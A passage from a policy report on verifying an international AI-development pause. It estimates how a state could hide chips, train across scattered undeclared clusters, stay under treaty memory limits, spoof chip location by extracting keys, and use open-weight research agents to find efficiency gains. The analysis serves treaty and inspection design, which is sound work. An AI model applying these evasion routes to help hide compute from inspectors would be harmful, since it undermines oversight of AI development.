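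Training across distant sites reduces this difference. Developers can make the groups of chips exchange gradients less often, though this makes training less efficient. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a July 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the largest successful run of this kind at about 0.1% of frontier scale. But frontier developers have had little reason to use widely scattered chips, so this record is weak evidence of what a determined state could do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives an example in which training a model across 20 sites costs 30% more than training it at one, which a state could easily afford.

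MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a simulation of such runs, based on published experiments. The results led MIRI to add a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes to the draft treaty's definition of a cluster that must be declared. MIRI estimates that this nearly doubles the cost of training a frontier-scale model on undeclared clusters and requires five times as many clusters. The limit hinders research much less, because an undeclared cluster could still host a capable research agent. At one byte per parameter, 1,280 gigabytes can hold a trillion-parameter model with some room left for its working memory.

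The research route needs larger groups of chips towards the end, for the trials that confirm an idea at scale and for the final training run. But a tenfold efficiency gain would shrink the site for the final run tenfold, so successful research would make the most visible part of the project harder to find.

### Tracking chips instead of buildings

Inspectors need to rely less on detecting sites by their size if they know where each chip went after it left the factory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips for this reason. A search for data centres would also cover far too much, since more than 80% of data-centre power goes to work other than AI. And some data centres hold classified government systems, which states would be reluctant to let foreigners inspect.

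Monitoring chip production would involve far fewer sites. Fewer than 20 plants make the processors, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make their fast memory. One company, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow every new chip from fabrication through packaging to installation at a declared site. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, this works about as well for ten chips as for ten thousand, although small thefts in transit would be easier than large ones. If tracking failed, the parties could halt production. A covert factory for frontier chips is not feasible today because it would need to be so large and complex.

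Inspectors could keep tracking chips after installation by counting them and watching them with cameras. Future chips could also confirm their location by answering signals from servers in known places. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so the delay in each reply sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from that server. This method requires the chip to keep a cryptographic key secret, and someone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

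All of this depends on access to factories in both countries. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, so American sales records would miss a growing share of China's AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that each government carries out the controls properly and do not examine how the other government would check this.

Tracking from the factory also cannot account for chips that were already missing when the treaty began. *Introducing Plan A*, another Astral Codex Ten essay, suggests that inspectors could trace existing chips outside the giant data centres through the customer records of Nvidia and its suppliers. In the Megaspeed case, for example, comparing imports with the processors on site revealed that about 50,000 were missing, but not where they were. A treaty could still treat an unexplained shortfall as grounds for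 an inspection or a penalty, whatever the size of the site where the chips ended up.

To find the chips themselves, inspectors would probably need information from people who know about them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence as three largely independent ways to expose an undeclared cluster. None of them requires the cluster to be visible from above, but all depend on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues doubt that these methods would work well against small deployments, which need few staff.

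Spreading a project over more sites adds chances of exposure, since each site needs technicians. Suppose, for illustration, that each site has a 5% chance of exposure in a year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one site is exposed that year is then 40% for a project with ten sites and 64% for one with 20. MIRI relies on this effect when it argues that a frontier-scale run on undeclared clusters could not stay secret, because it would need tens of thousands of them. A research project could be much smaller, so this effect would be less likely to expose it.

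Searches at short notice, known as challenge inspections, also work on sites of any size. Inspectors need an address, which would usually have to come from a whistleblower, an intelligence service or a gap in the chip records. MIRI hopes that inspecting one site in a scattered training run would turn up network evidence of the others. Research sites exchange much less data than sites sharing a training run, so inspectors would probably find less of this evidence.

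Treaty designers should assume, based on public evidence, that a determined state could hide 10,000 H100e, and they can't safely rule out 100,000. The larger number is 0.5% of the 20.2 million H100e in Epoch AI's inventory, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99.5% of the world's AI compute to rule it out by counting alone.

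## What past algorithmic advances cost to find

A few hundred chips at a hidden site could run many small experiments. Whether those experiments would produce a large efficiency gain depends on how much compute it took to find similar gains in the past, and on how well small experiments predict results at full scale.

### The published cost of 36 improvements

Barnett built his catalogue of pretraining improvements from two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3, because their developers had described the training in detail. He listed the improvements used in these models and their direct predecessors. He then found the paper that introduced each improvement and added up the operations in all the training runs it reported, including runs that only tested a variant. Where the researchers had named their chips, he also recorded the chips' combined speed.

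Finding the transformer took very little compute. The experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced it used 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight P100 chips, which together have less than a tenth of the speed of one H100. A single H100 could repeat them all in a little over a day. Multi-token prediction, a 2024 method that trains a model to predict several upcoming pieces of text at once, is the entry that took the most compute, at 3.85 × 10^23 FLOP. Repeating that work would take 32 H100e running for a year.

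Developing the Zero Redundancy Optimizer (ZeRO) in 2019 took few operations but required hardware equal to about 50 H100s. When many chips train a model together, each normally keeps its own copy of some of the same working data. ZeRO saves memory by dividing those data among the chips. This does not change the mathematical result, so its inventors could check it without training a whole model. Barnett found nine improvements whose experiments took a negligible number of operations. Most were methods for making many chips work together. The one that needed the most hardware used the equivalent of nearly 500 H100s.

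The half of the catalogue that took the least compute, at most about 10^21 FLOP per improvement, is also the older half. None of the 18 improvements that took less than 10^21 FLOP dates from 2024, while seven of the eight from 2024 took more than 6 × 10^22 FLOP. The median for those eight is 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which would take a cluster of 16 H100s seven or eight months. Barnett's result for a cap of eight H100s is based on the 23 improvements whose hardware he could establish, none of which is from 2024.

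Excluding the nine improvements that took a negligible number of operations, the compute used to find each new improvement grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). Hardware speed grew 2.1-fold a year. Chip performance per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more money on each improvement. If the trends in compute and hardware speed continue, the median improvement in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s.

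These trends show how much compute researchers used, which may be more than they needed, since people with more chips tend to run bigger experiments. Barnett expects that researchers under a compute cap would run smaller trials, stop unpromising ones sooner and look for improvements that suit small budgets. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically unless they are very tight.

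The total matters more to a covert project than the median. The operations in Barnett's table add up to about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 1,500 H100e-months, and the half of the improvements that took the least compute account for less than 0.2% of that. The total is only about half the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. A site with 125 H100e could do that much computation in a year, but it would be too small to run some of the tests, which need hundreds of chips at once.

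### The cost of ideas that fail

Anyone repeating those experiments would already know which ideas work. Barnett could count only what researchers published, so his figures leave out most failed attempts, the earlier research that each paper built on, and much of the later testing at scale. He could include later testing for fill-in-the-middle training, which teaches a model to supply a missing passage from the text on both sides. The original research took 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP, and DeepSeek's own validation later took more, at 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP.

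Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, measured how often published ideas fail. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model with each of 19 proposed changes to the transformer and compared each version with an unmodified baseline on 12 tests. Six changes appeared to help, but only two still did after a statistical correction for making so many comparisons. One of those two failed to train at 3 billion parameters. The other raised the average score at 1.2 billion parameters by 0.9 percentage points. Narang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2021 about more than 40 earlier changes.

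Training a model takes roughly six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. By this common rule, a run at 1.2 billion parameters takes about 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP and one at 3 billion takes about 1.1 × 10^21. The whole comparison, including repeated runs to measure random variation, therefore took about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 90 times as much as a single small run, and yielded one confirmed but fairly modest gain. Zhao and colleagues used the same training settings for every change, so a project that tuned the settings for each one might get some of the failed changes to work, but it would need more compute.

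Even so, 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP is only 15 H100e-months. Failures raise the compute needed for research far above Barnett's median, but at this scale a small hidden site could still have enough for them. A project needs more compute if it has to repeat the process with models large enough to predict the behaviour of the one it wants to build.

### What developers spend on experiments

Company accounts include spending on research that failed. Denain and Wu's estimated spending shares imply that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $9.40 on other research and development compute for every dollar it spent on the final training runs of released models. The ratio was about 7 to 1 at Z.ai and 3.4 to 1 at MiniMax.

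Denain and Wu took the two Chinese companies' research spending from documents filed for their stock-market listings in January 2026. They estimated the cost of the final runs from the number of operations used to train each model, an assumed utilization and a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. The result for MiniMax depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which accounts for about 40% of the company's estimated final training cost. Without the Hailuo family, the final runs' share of MiniMax's spending falls from 22.6% to 12.2%, which would be close to the shares for OpenAI and Z.ai. The 12.2% figure is somewhat too low, because the total still includes the research behind the Hailuo models.

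No newer breakdown of research compute has appeared for a frontier company. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, but Epoch still uses the 2024 estimate of how OpenAI divides its research compute.

Counting operations would give lower ratios, but dollars are better for estimating the number of hidden chips. The money pays for chip-hours, and a state has to hide an idle chip as carefully as a busy one.

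These ratios probably overstate how much experiment compute a covert project would need, because it could skip some of what a company explores. They also don't measure how much research a given efficiency gain requires. If two companies used the same amount of compute on experiments, one that cut the compute for its final run tenfold would have a higher ratio than one whose experiments achieved nothing. Still, the ratios make it hard to believe that a developer can find and confirm better methods with a small fraction of the compute used in its final run.

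### Advances that grow with scale

Small experiments are useful only if they identify the methods that will work in a large run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) found that much of the progress since 2012 came from advances that give small models a modest benefit, which grows with compute.

Gundlach and colleagues started from an estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) that pretraining became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They tried to reproduce this gain by adding up the effects of individual improvements. In ablation experiments, which remove or replace one component of a model at a time, they measured how much compute a small transformer needed to reach the same accuracy without each improvement. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a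 factor of two. Their effects also overlapped. Multiplying the separate effects, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold gain.

Next they trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, to find out how the difference between the designs changes with compute. They measured each model's loss, which is its average error in predicting text, and subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the error that no model can avoid. The remaining loss fell in proportion to *C*^−0.093 for transformers and *C*^−0.067 for LSTMs, where *C* is training compute. Setting the two losses equal gives the transformer's efficiency gain over an LSTM trained with compute *C*:

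*g*(*C*) ∝ *C*^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ *C*^0.28.

Every tenfold increase in compute therefore nearly doubles the transformer's advantage. The advantage was 7.9-fold at an easy accuracy target and 29-fold at a harder one. Extrapolating to typical 2017 training runs gives about 77-fold.

The other scale-dependent advance concerns how developers divide compute between model size and training data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. The "Chinchilla" study of 2022 found that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. The two rules give similar results in small training runs, but the difference grows as runs get larger.

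For a training run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic advances since 2012 have improved efficiency 3,360-fold. The transformer contributes a factor of 352, the Chinchilla rule 3.7 and everything else 2.6. The transformer and the Chinchilla rule, whose benefits depend on scale, account for 88% of the gain when the factors are compared by their logarithms, since they multiply. In a run of only 10^16 FLOP, all the advances together might reduce the compute needed by a factor of 20, which is less than chips improved over a decade.

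The extrapolation is the weak point. The final experiments took three days on eight V100s, an older type of chip, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) calls projecting such results across five orders of magnitude heroic. Varying the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction gives a total gain of anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, though the two scale-dependent advances account for most of the gain in every case. Gundlach and colleagues also admit that better-tuned LSTMs might have scaled better, and they ran no experiments on training data.

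Their figure for scale-dependent advances could also be too low, because they treat mixture-of-experts, a design in which only part of the model processes each piece of text, as a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute. One found a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP, and the other found a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP.

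### What a project limited to small models would miss

A covert project that can test only small models might not recognise its best ideas. Suppose a new method improves with scale as fast as the transformer did, and increases compute efficiency 1.2-fold at 10^21 FLOP. A gain that small is easy to mistake for random variation between runs, but at 10^24 FLOP it would be about eightfold. Gundlach and colleagues add that some methods might make small models worse and large ones better.

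In Barnett's catalogue, the Chinchilla study took about 10^23 FLOP, but the transformer, by far the most important scale-dependent advance, took less than a thousandth of that. Its advantage was already large at the scale of 2017, so researchers could notice it without huge models. The next such advance may be harder to find, because many people have been able to search with small models for years and have probably noticed anything that looks impressive there. Forethought describes successive pools of improvements that researchers can reach only as training runs get larger.

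Researchers may also have found advances that favour large runs because they were looking for them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests this explanation for Gundlach and colleagues' result, since developers knew they would soon have more compute and so had good reason to develop methods that would use it. A project with a fixed stock of hidden chips would instead look for methods that don't need more compute. Barnett expects the same shift under a cap, but nobody has measured how much progress it would allow.

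Scale-dependence strengthens the case for capping training runs. Forethought argues that such a cap would slow progress more than the usual estimates imply, which makes a ban on research less necessary. Using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures, it calculates that efficiency doubled about every seven months while compute was growing, but would have doubled only every 13 months at a constant 10^18 FLOP. Scher infers from the same research that anyone who wants to validate ideas at scale will need more chips and will be easier to detect. Both arguments are weaker if researchers can make small experiments more informative.

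### Getting more out of small experiments

*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) argues that small models have misled researchers mainly because they were badly tuned. Before training a model, developers choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. Small models are much more sensitive to these choices than large ones. Lourie and colleagues could not find a reliable relationship between compute and loss when they tried four or 16 combinations of settings at each model size. The relationship became visible with 64 combinations and accurate with 256.

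Such a search takes little compute for very small models. A model with 4 million parameters trains in under an hour on a single chip, so trying 256 combinations takes at most 11 days on that chip. Lourie and colleagues used this method to work out where to put a transformer's normalization layers, which keep its internal values in a stable range. The field had taken years to settle that question.

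However, the largest model they tested had 268 million parameters, and they warn that small errors build up when researchers extrapolate further. They recommend using small models to learn which design improves faster with scale, rather than to predict exact results. They also think research on training data probably needs other techniques.

A second approach is to test particular skills on artificial tasks. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) examined Canon layers, small additions to a model that pass information between neighbouring words. In ordinary pretraining with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, their benefit was barely detectable. With 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, they reduced the training data needed by roughly 30%. Artificial tasks had already shown the benefit with a hundredth to a thousandth of the compute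 per run.

The first of those numbers is close to the 10^21 FLOP at which half of Barnett's improvements were discoverable. A project that relied on ordinary training runs of that size would probably have rejected Canon layers. It could have found them with little compute by using the artificial tasks, but it would still have needed something like the larger run, about 48 H100e-months, to confirm that they work in a real language model. The designs also differed in multi-step reasoning on the artificial tasks, but these differences did not appear in ordinary pretraining, even at the larger scale, because none of the models learned to reason in two steps.

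### How fast algorithms improve

The draft treaty assumes that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls threefold each year. This figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who fitted a statistical model to hundreds of published language models. They left out changes in how performance scales with compute because these appeared negligible in their data, but experiments by Gundlach and colleagues cast doubt on that choice.

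Later estimates range widely, partly because they measure different things. At one end, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with the public designs and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. At the other, Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly later developers match a capability somebody has already reached.

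| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time to a tenfold gain at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patel and Han | Public designs and data at 10^19 FLOP, 2019–2025 | 1.57-fold | 5 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining methods as compute grew, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | 3 years |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3-fold (95% interval 1.5 to 64) | 2 years |
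| Epoch AI | All training, including post-training | 10-fold (80% interval 2 to 50) | 1 year |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* | Matching a capability already reached | 60-fold | 7 months |

The tenfold figure is the most recent overall judgement, but it is a personal best guess by Anson Ho, lead author of the 2024 study. Ho notes that the estimates assume all developers have equally good methods at any one time, which is plainly false. Ho also finds the higher rates hard to reconcile with the visible changes in models. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 have broadly similar designs, yet tenfold a year would mean a millionfold improvement over the nearly six years between them.

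Better data may explain part of the difference. In Patel and Han's experiments, newer datasets made training 12 times as efficient over six years, while newer model designs made it only 3.7 times as efficient. Automated researchers could test many data improvements by training small models on different selections of text. But small trials can exaggerate these gains. Patel and Han suspect that filtering matters less for large models, which have room to also learn from poorer text. Forethought cites research in which filtering became less useful as compute increased.

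The 60-fold rate applies to a covert project only if it is catching up and can train its model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. In an early example, DistilBERT kept 97% of the original model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. A state could use distillation to get a capability already present in an open-weight or stolen model, although it might then have little reason to train anything. If it wanted a model more capable than any it had access to, distillation would not be enough, and the lower rates would be a better guide.

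A covert project would have far fewer chips than the industry that achieved these rates, but it might not have to discover every method itself. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that improvements shared across the industry raised efficiency 7.5-fold over the period it covers, and that the compute different developers needed for the same capability varied by a factor of up to 61. Some companies evidently know much better methods than others. A state that stole the better methods, or hired people who knew them, could become much more efficient with almost no experiments.

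## What AI research agents have found and how many chips they need

A covert project that cannot steal better methods has to discover them itself. To do so, it needs a model that can do research and enough chips to run many copies of it.

### Open-weight models as researchers

The project does not have to train its first AI researchers, because it can download open-weight models. In December 2026 the strongest of these was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match the scores of proprietary models. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best proprietary models and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

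Other measurements give longer delays. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026 on its combined index of capability. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the gap at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can prepare a model for public questions, so the private tests are probably a better guide to unfamiliar work such as research. AI companies also have better models than the ones they sell. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Builds AI* that companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them.

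A treaty that halted frontier development would make the delay less important, because open-weight models would stay available and frontier models would stop getting further ahead of them. The project would then only need a model good enough at research.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is at least good at programming. Terminal-Bench 4.0 tests whether a model can complete tasks at a computer's command line, which is much of what running an experiment involves. Kimi's developer, Moonshot, reports a score of 65.7%, compared with 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to 字母榜's *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured Kimi's score at 67%. These scores are weak evidence of whether a model can choose experiments worth running.

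Post-training can also improve an open-weight model quickly. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) explains that Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July. The model's rating on a test of professional tasks rose by 312 points in three months. On the usual scale for such ratings, judges would prefer the newer version's work about 86% of the time. A covert project could hope for a similar improvement in AI research if it broke the draft treaty's limit on post-training.

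### How many agents a chip can run

Running an agent mostly means generating tokens, as the model reasons, writes code and issues commands. The number of agents that a stock of chips can run at once is

agents = chips × output tokens per second per chip ÷ output tokens per second per agent.

DeepSeek published figures in early 2025 for the servers that ran its V3 and R1 models. Each server had eight H800 chips and produced 14,800 output tokens per second, according to Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*. That is 1,850 per chip. For 1,000 chips and agents that each generate 50 tokens per second, the formula gives

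1,000 × 1,850 ÷ 50 = 37,000 agents.

This answer is too high because the two speeds in the formula depend on each other. To generate a token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, and one reading can serve many agents at once. A chip that serves more agents produces more tokens in total, but each agent waits longer for its next one. DeepSeek's chips each produced 1,850 tokens per second, while each stream of text received only about 20. DeepSeek's figure therefore implies 92,500 streams at about 20 tokens per second, and it does not directly give the number of streams possible at 50 tokens per second.

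*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) shows how quickly the number of agents a chip can run falls when the agents have to work faster. In its tests of DeepSeek-R1 on Huawei's Ascend 910 chips, each chip could serve 96 streams at 20 tokens per second, 24 at 41, or 8 at 67. A thousand of these chips could thus run between 8,000 and 24,000 agents at 50 tokens per second. A covert project could run more agents at a lower speed, but each agent would then take longer to finish each step of its work.

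The figure of 1,850 also leaves out the chips on the separate servers that DeepSeek used to process input. Over one day, DeepSeek generated 168 billion output tokens on an average of 226.75 servers, or about 1,070 tokens per second for each chip in use. At roughly 21 tokens per second per stream, 1,000 chips could serve about 51,000 streams.

Newer software has raised the output of similar chips only modestly. The developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, report 2,200 tokens per second for DeepSeek's model on an H200, which has the same processor as the H100 but more memory. New chips have brought much larger gains, but an estimate for research agents must also account for how agents use a model.

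### Why research agents need more than chat users

The average conversation in DeepSeek's data was about 5,000 tokens long. An agent collects far more text as it works, because everything it reads and the result of every command stay in its context, the text the model uses to generate the next token. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a benchmark built from recordings of agents solving problems in public code repositories, in sessions of up to 200 steps, with an average input of about 27,000 tokens. The benchmark replays many of these sessions at once to find how many agents a system can run while keeping each one acceptably fast.

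Nvidia reports that in a test with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a newer open-weight model, each of its GB300 chips could run 57.5 agents at 30 tokens per second, while each H200 could run 1.4. At those rates, a thousand GB300s could run 57,500 agents and a thousand H200s could run 1,400.

The difference is much smaller when measured per H100e, but it remains. A GB300 performs about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so it runs about 23 agents per H100e, compared with 1.4 for the H200. An inspector who knew only that 1,000 H100e were missing could not tell whether they would support 1,400 agents or 23,000.

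Part of this gap comes from how the test was set up. Nvidia tuned the software for the GB300, whereas Artificial Analysis had to configure the H200 itself and warns that the older chip may have more room for improvement. The GB300s also ran as a rack of 72 chips with very fast links between them, which scattered servers would not have.

| Model and chip | Average or test context | Speed per agent | Agents per 1,000 chips | Source |
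| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V3/R1, H800 | About 5,000 tokens | About 21 tokens/s | 51,000 | Atlas Cloud |
| DeepSeek-R1, Ascend 910 | About 4,000 tokens | 41 tokens/s | 24,000 | *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* |
| DeepSeek-R1, Ascend 910 | About 4,000 tokens | 67 tokens/s | 8,000 | *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GB300 | About 27,000 tokens | 30 tokens/s | 57,500 | NVIDIA |
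| DeepSeek V4 Pro, H200 | About 27,000 tokens | 30 tokens/s | 1,400 | NVIDIA |

The two Ascend rows leave out the chips that process input, so they are somewhat too high.

Long contexts reduce the number of sessions a chip can run at once because they fill its memory. A model stores intermediate results for every token in the context to avoid recalculating them at each step. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) tested this in *AgentX* with longer sessions recorded from programmers at their research firm, SemiAnalysis. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, half of all requests had more than 88,000 tokens of input. Eight B300 chips had room for the stored results of about 43 million tokens, nearly enough for 384 sessions at once, or 48 per chip. Eight B200s had room for 22 million tokens. Both capacities work out to about 112,000 tokens per session.

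The B300 could hold twice as many tokens as the B200 with only 50% more memory, because the model's parameters take up the same space on both chips and nearly all the extra memory is free for contexts. Old chips have the least room for contexts, since a large model's parameters fill most of their memory. Servers can move some of the stored results to slower memory, but SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* found that H200s doing this became unreasonably slow as the number of users grew.

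### Running a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro

All the agent counts so far are for models smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has about 3 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion and uses 49 billion. Kimi therefore needs about twice as much arithmetic per token, so a chip could probably run about half as many agents on Kimi as on DeepSeek, or fewer if memory is short.

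Even at half a byte per parameter, the model takes up 1,500 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding one copy would take 19 of them, with no room for any agent's context. Quilici and colleagues found that its slightly smaller predecessor, Kimi K3, did not fit on a server with eight B200s and ran poorly on chips of the H100's generation, partly because nobody had tuned the software for them. In SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison*, a GB300 handles 112 times as many tokens per second as an H200 when each user receives 212 tokens per second. That count includes input, so it does not fit the formula for agents, and few research agents would need such speed, but the comparison shows how badly old chips can perform with the largest models.

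An undeclared cluster within the draft treaty's memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes could not hold Kimi K3.1 Pro, even at half a byte per parameter, but it could hold DeepSeek V4 Pro, which takes up about 800 gigabytes. At the H200's rate of 1.4 agents per chip, 16 chips would run about 22 agents. Sixteen H100s would run fewer because they have less memory. The limit will become less useful if developers fit the same research ability into smaller models. Scher warns that models small enough to run on consumer hardware would be especially hard to detect.

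Better software can let the same chips run more agents. In *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) followed DeepSeek V4 Pro for six weeks after its release. Better software alone raised the output of B200 chips, at 50 tokens per second per user, from 300,000 to nearly 500,000 tokens per second per megawatt. A treaty that based its tolerance for hidden chips on how many agents each chip can run would have to revise that tolerance often.

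### The share of a covert project's chips that agents would use

A project running 1,000 agents at 30 tokens per second would need about 710 H200s or 18 GB300s with DeepSeek V4 Pro. With Kimi K3.1 Pro, at half as many agents per chip, it would need about 35 GB300s. A state that had hidden 10,000 H100e of chips would use about 7% of that compute if the chips were H200s and less than 1% if they were GB300s.

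The real share could be smaller, because these counts are based on agents that are almost always busy. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, an agent waits about a second for a typical command to finish. An agent that has launched a training run may wait for hours, and the chips that run it can serve other agents in the meantime. If agents spent three quarters of their time waiting for experiments, the same chips could support four times as many agents.

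The chips needed to run these agents would also fit in buildings that inspectors are unlikely to notice. Shan and colleagues estimate that a B200 uses about 2.2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment. If a GB300 needs 2.5 kilowatts, a one-megawatt site could hold 400 of them and run 23,000 agents. A site that size can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel.

So the compute for running agents, *A*, would rarely stop a project that had a few thousand modern chips. On older chips, it takes up a substantial share of the total, although still less than half in this example. The agents would use most of the remaining compute for experiments, and how much they need depends on the kind of advance they are looking for.

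### Advances that need no training runs

Some algorithms can be found by reasoning alone. In November 2026 the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a new algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network, and it makes no random choices. The problem had been open for decades. According to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the three wrote that OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra had produced the main ideas and that they had checked and simplified the result.

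A reader can check such an algorithm by following the proof, so finding it takes only the compute for running the model. Researchers have no such proof that a new model design will learn better from text, so they have to train it to find out. A covert project looking for better training methods would therefore need chips for these tests as well as for running its agents.

Improvements to how chips carry out a known calculation are an exception, because an agent can check in seconds or minutes whether a rewritten program gives the same answer faster. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system in which Google's Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores every version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve made one important calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster on average, which reduced total training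 time by 1%. It also found a better way to assign jobs to machines, which recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity.

These savings are valuable to a company of Google's size. A 1% saving on a 10^26 FLOP run is 10^24 FLOP, or 1,000 H100e-months. A covert project, however, would need hundreds of 1% savings to reduce the compute for its final run tenfold, because each one is an efficiency gain of only 1.01x.

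Even perfect programs of this kind could not produce a tenfold gain at ordinary utilization. If a training job already uses 40% of the chips' peak speed, software that used all of it would make the job 2.5 times as fast. At 15%, the bottom of Denain and Wu's range for pretraining on H800s, the limit is just under sevenfold. A larger gain would require doing less arithmetic or using a lower-precision number format. Either can change how well the model learns, so the agents would have to test the effect with training runs.

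A covert project could also look for more methods like ZeRO, which help many chips work together, but most of a large efficiency gain would have to come from model designs, data and training settings.

### Advances that need training runs

Agents have also begun to do this kind of research. In *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, Liu, Nan and colleagues (2025) let AI agents search for new versions of linear attention, a way for a model to relate the words in a text with less compute than standard attention. The agents proposed designs, wrote the code, trained small models and used the results to choose the next designs. They ran 1,773 experiments in 20,000 chip-hours, and the paper reports 106 designs that beat earlier ones.

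The whole search took 20,000 chip-hours, so 28 chips could have run it in about a month. This shows that automated research needs little compute when the models are small, but it doesn't show that the designs would reduce the compute needed for a frontier training run. A system that tries hundreds of designs will pick some that did well by chance, and the agents would need larger trials to tell these apart from real improvements.

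IFP, an American think tank, describes two tests at Anthropic that compared agents with people. In one, models had a fixed time to speed up the training of an AI model, and recent models significantly outperformed humans. In the other, models proposed and tested hypotheses about an open problem in AI safety. They improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers given a similar amount of time (five to seven days).

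The second test is closer to the work a covert project would need, because the agents had to decide what to try. But the comparison group was only two people, and the task had a clear measure of success. The result is good evidence that agents can search effectively for methods once someone has defined what counts as an improvement, but weaker evidence that they can set the direction of a research programme.

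In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues describe how AI agents at Anthropic looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open-weight models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

Chen and colleagues chose failures that they could already measure, and a covert project's main goal, more efficient training, is also easy to measure. Pretraining has a standard score, the error in predicting text, so an agent can compare two small training runs without human judgement. In this respect, efficiency research suits agents better than much of AI safety research does. But agents that search harder for a good score on small models may also find more methods that don't work on larger ones.

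AI systems have improved most on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. IFP also questions whether those gains will carry over to tasks where nobody can say exactly what a correct answer is. If they don't, a covert project could get much more efficient at pretraining and still struggle to build the general-purpose model it wanted.

### What AI companies report about their own research

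AI companies have thousands of agents, skilled researchers and far more chips than any covert project. If research agents greatly accelerated progress, the speedup should appear at these companies first.

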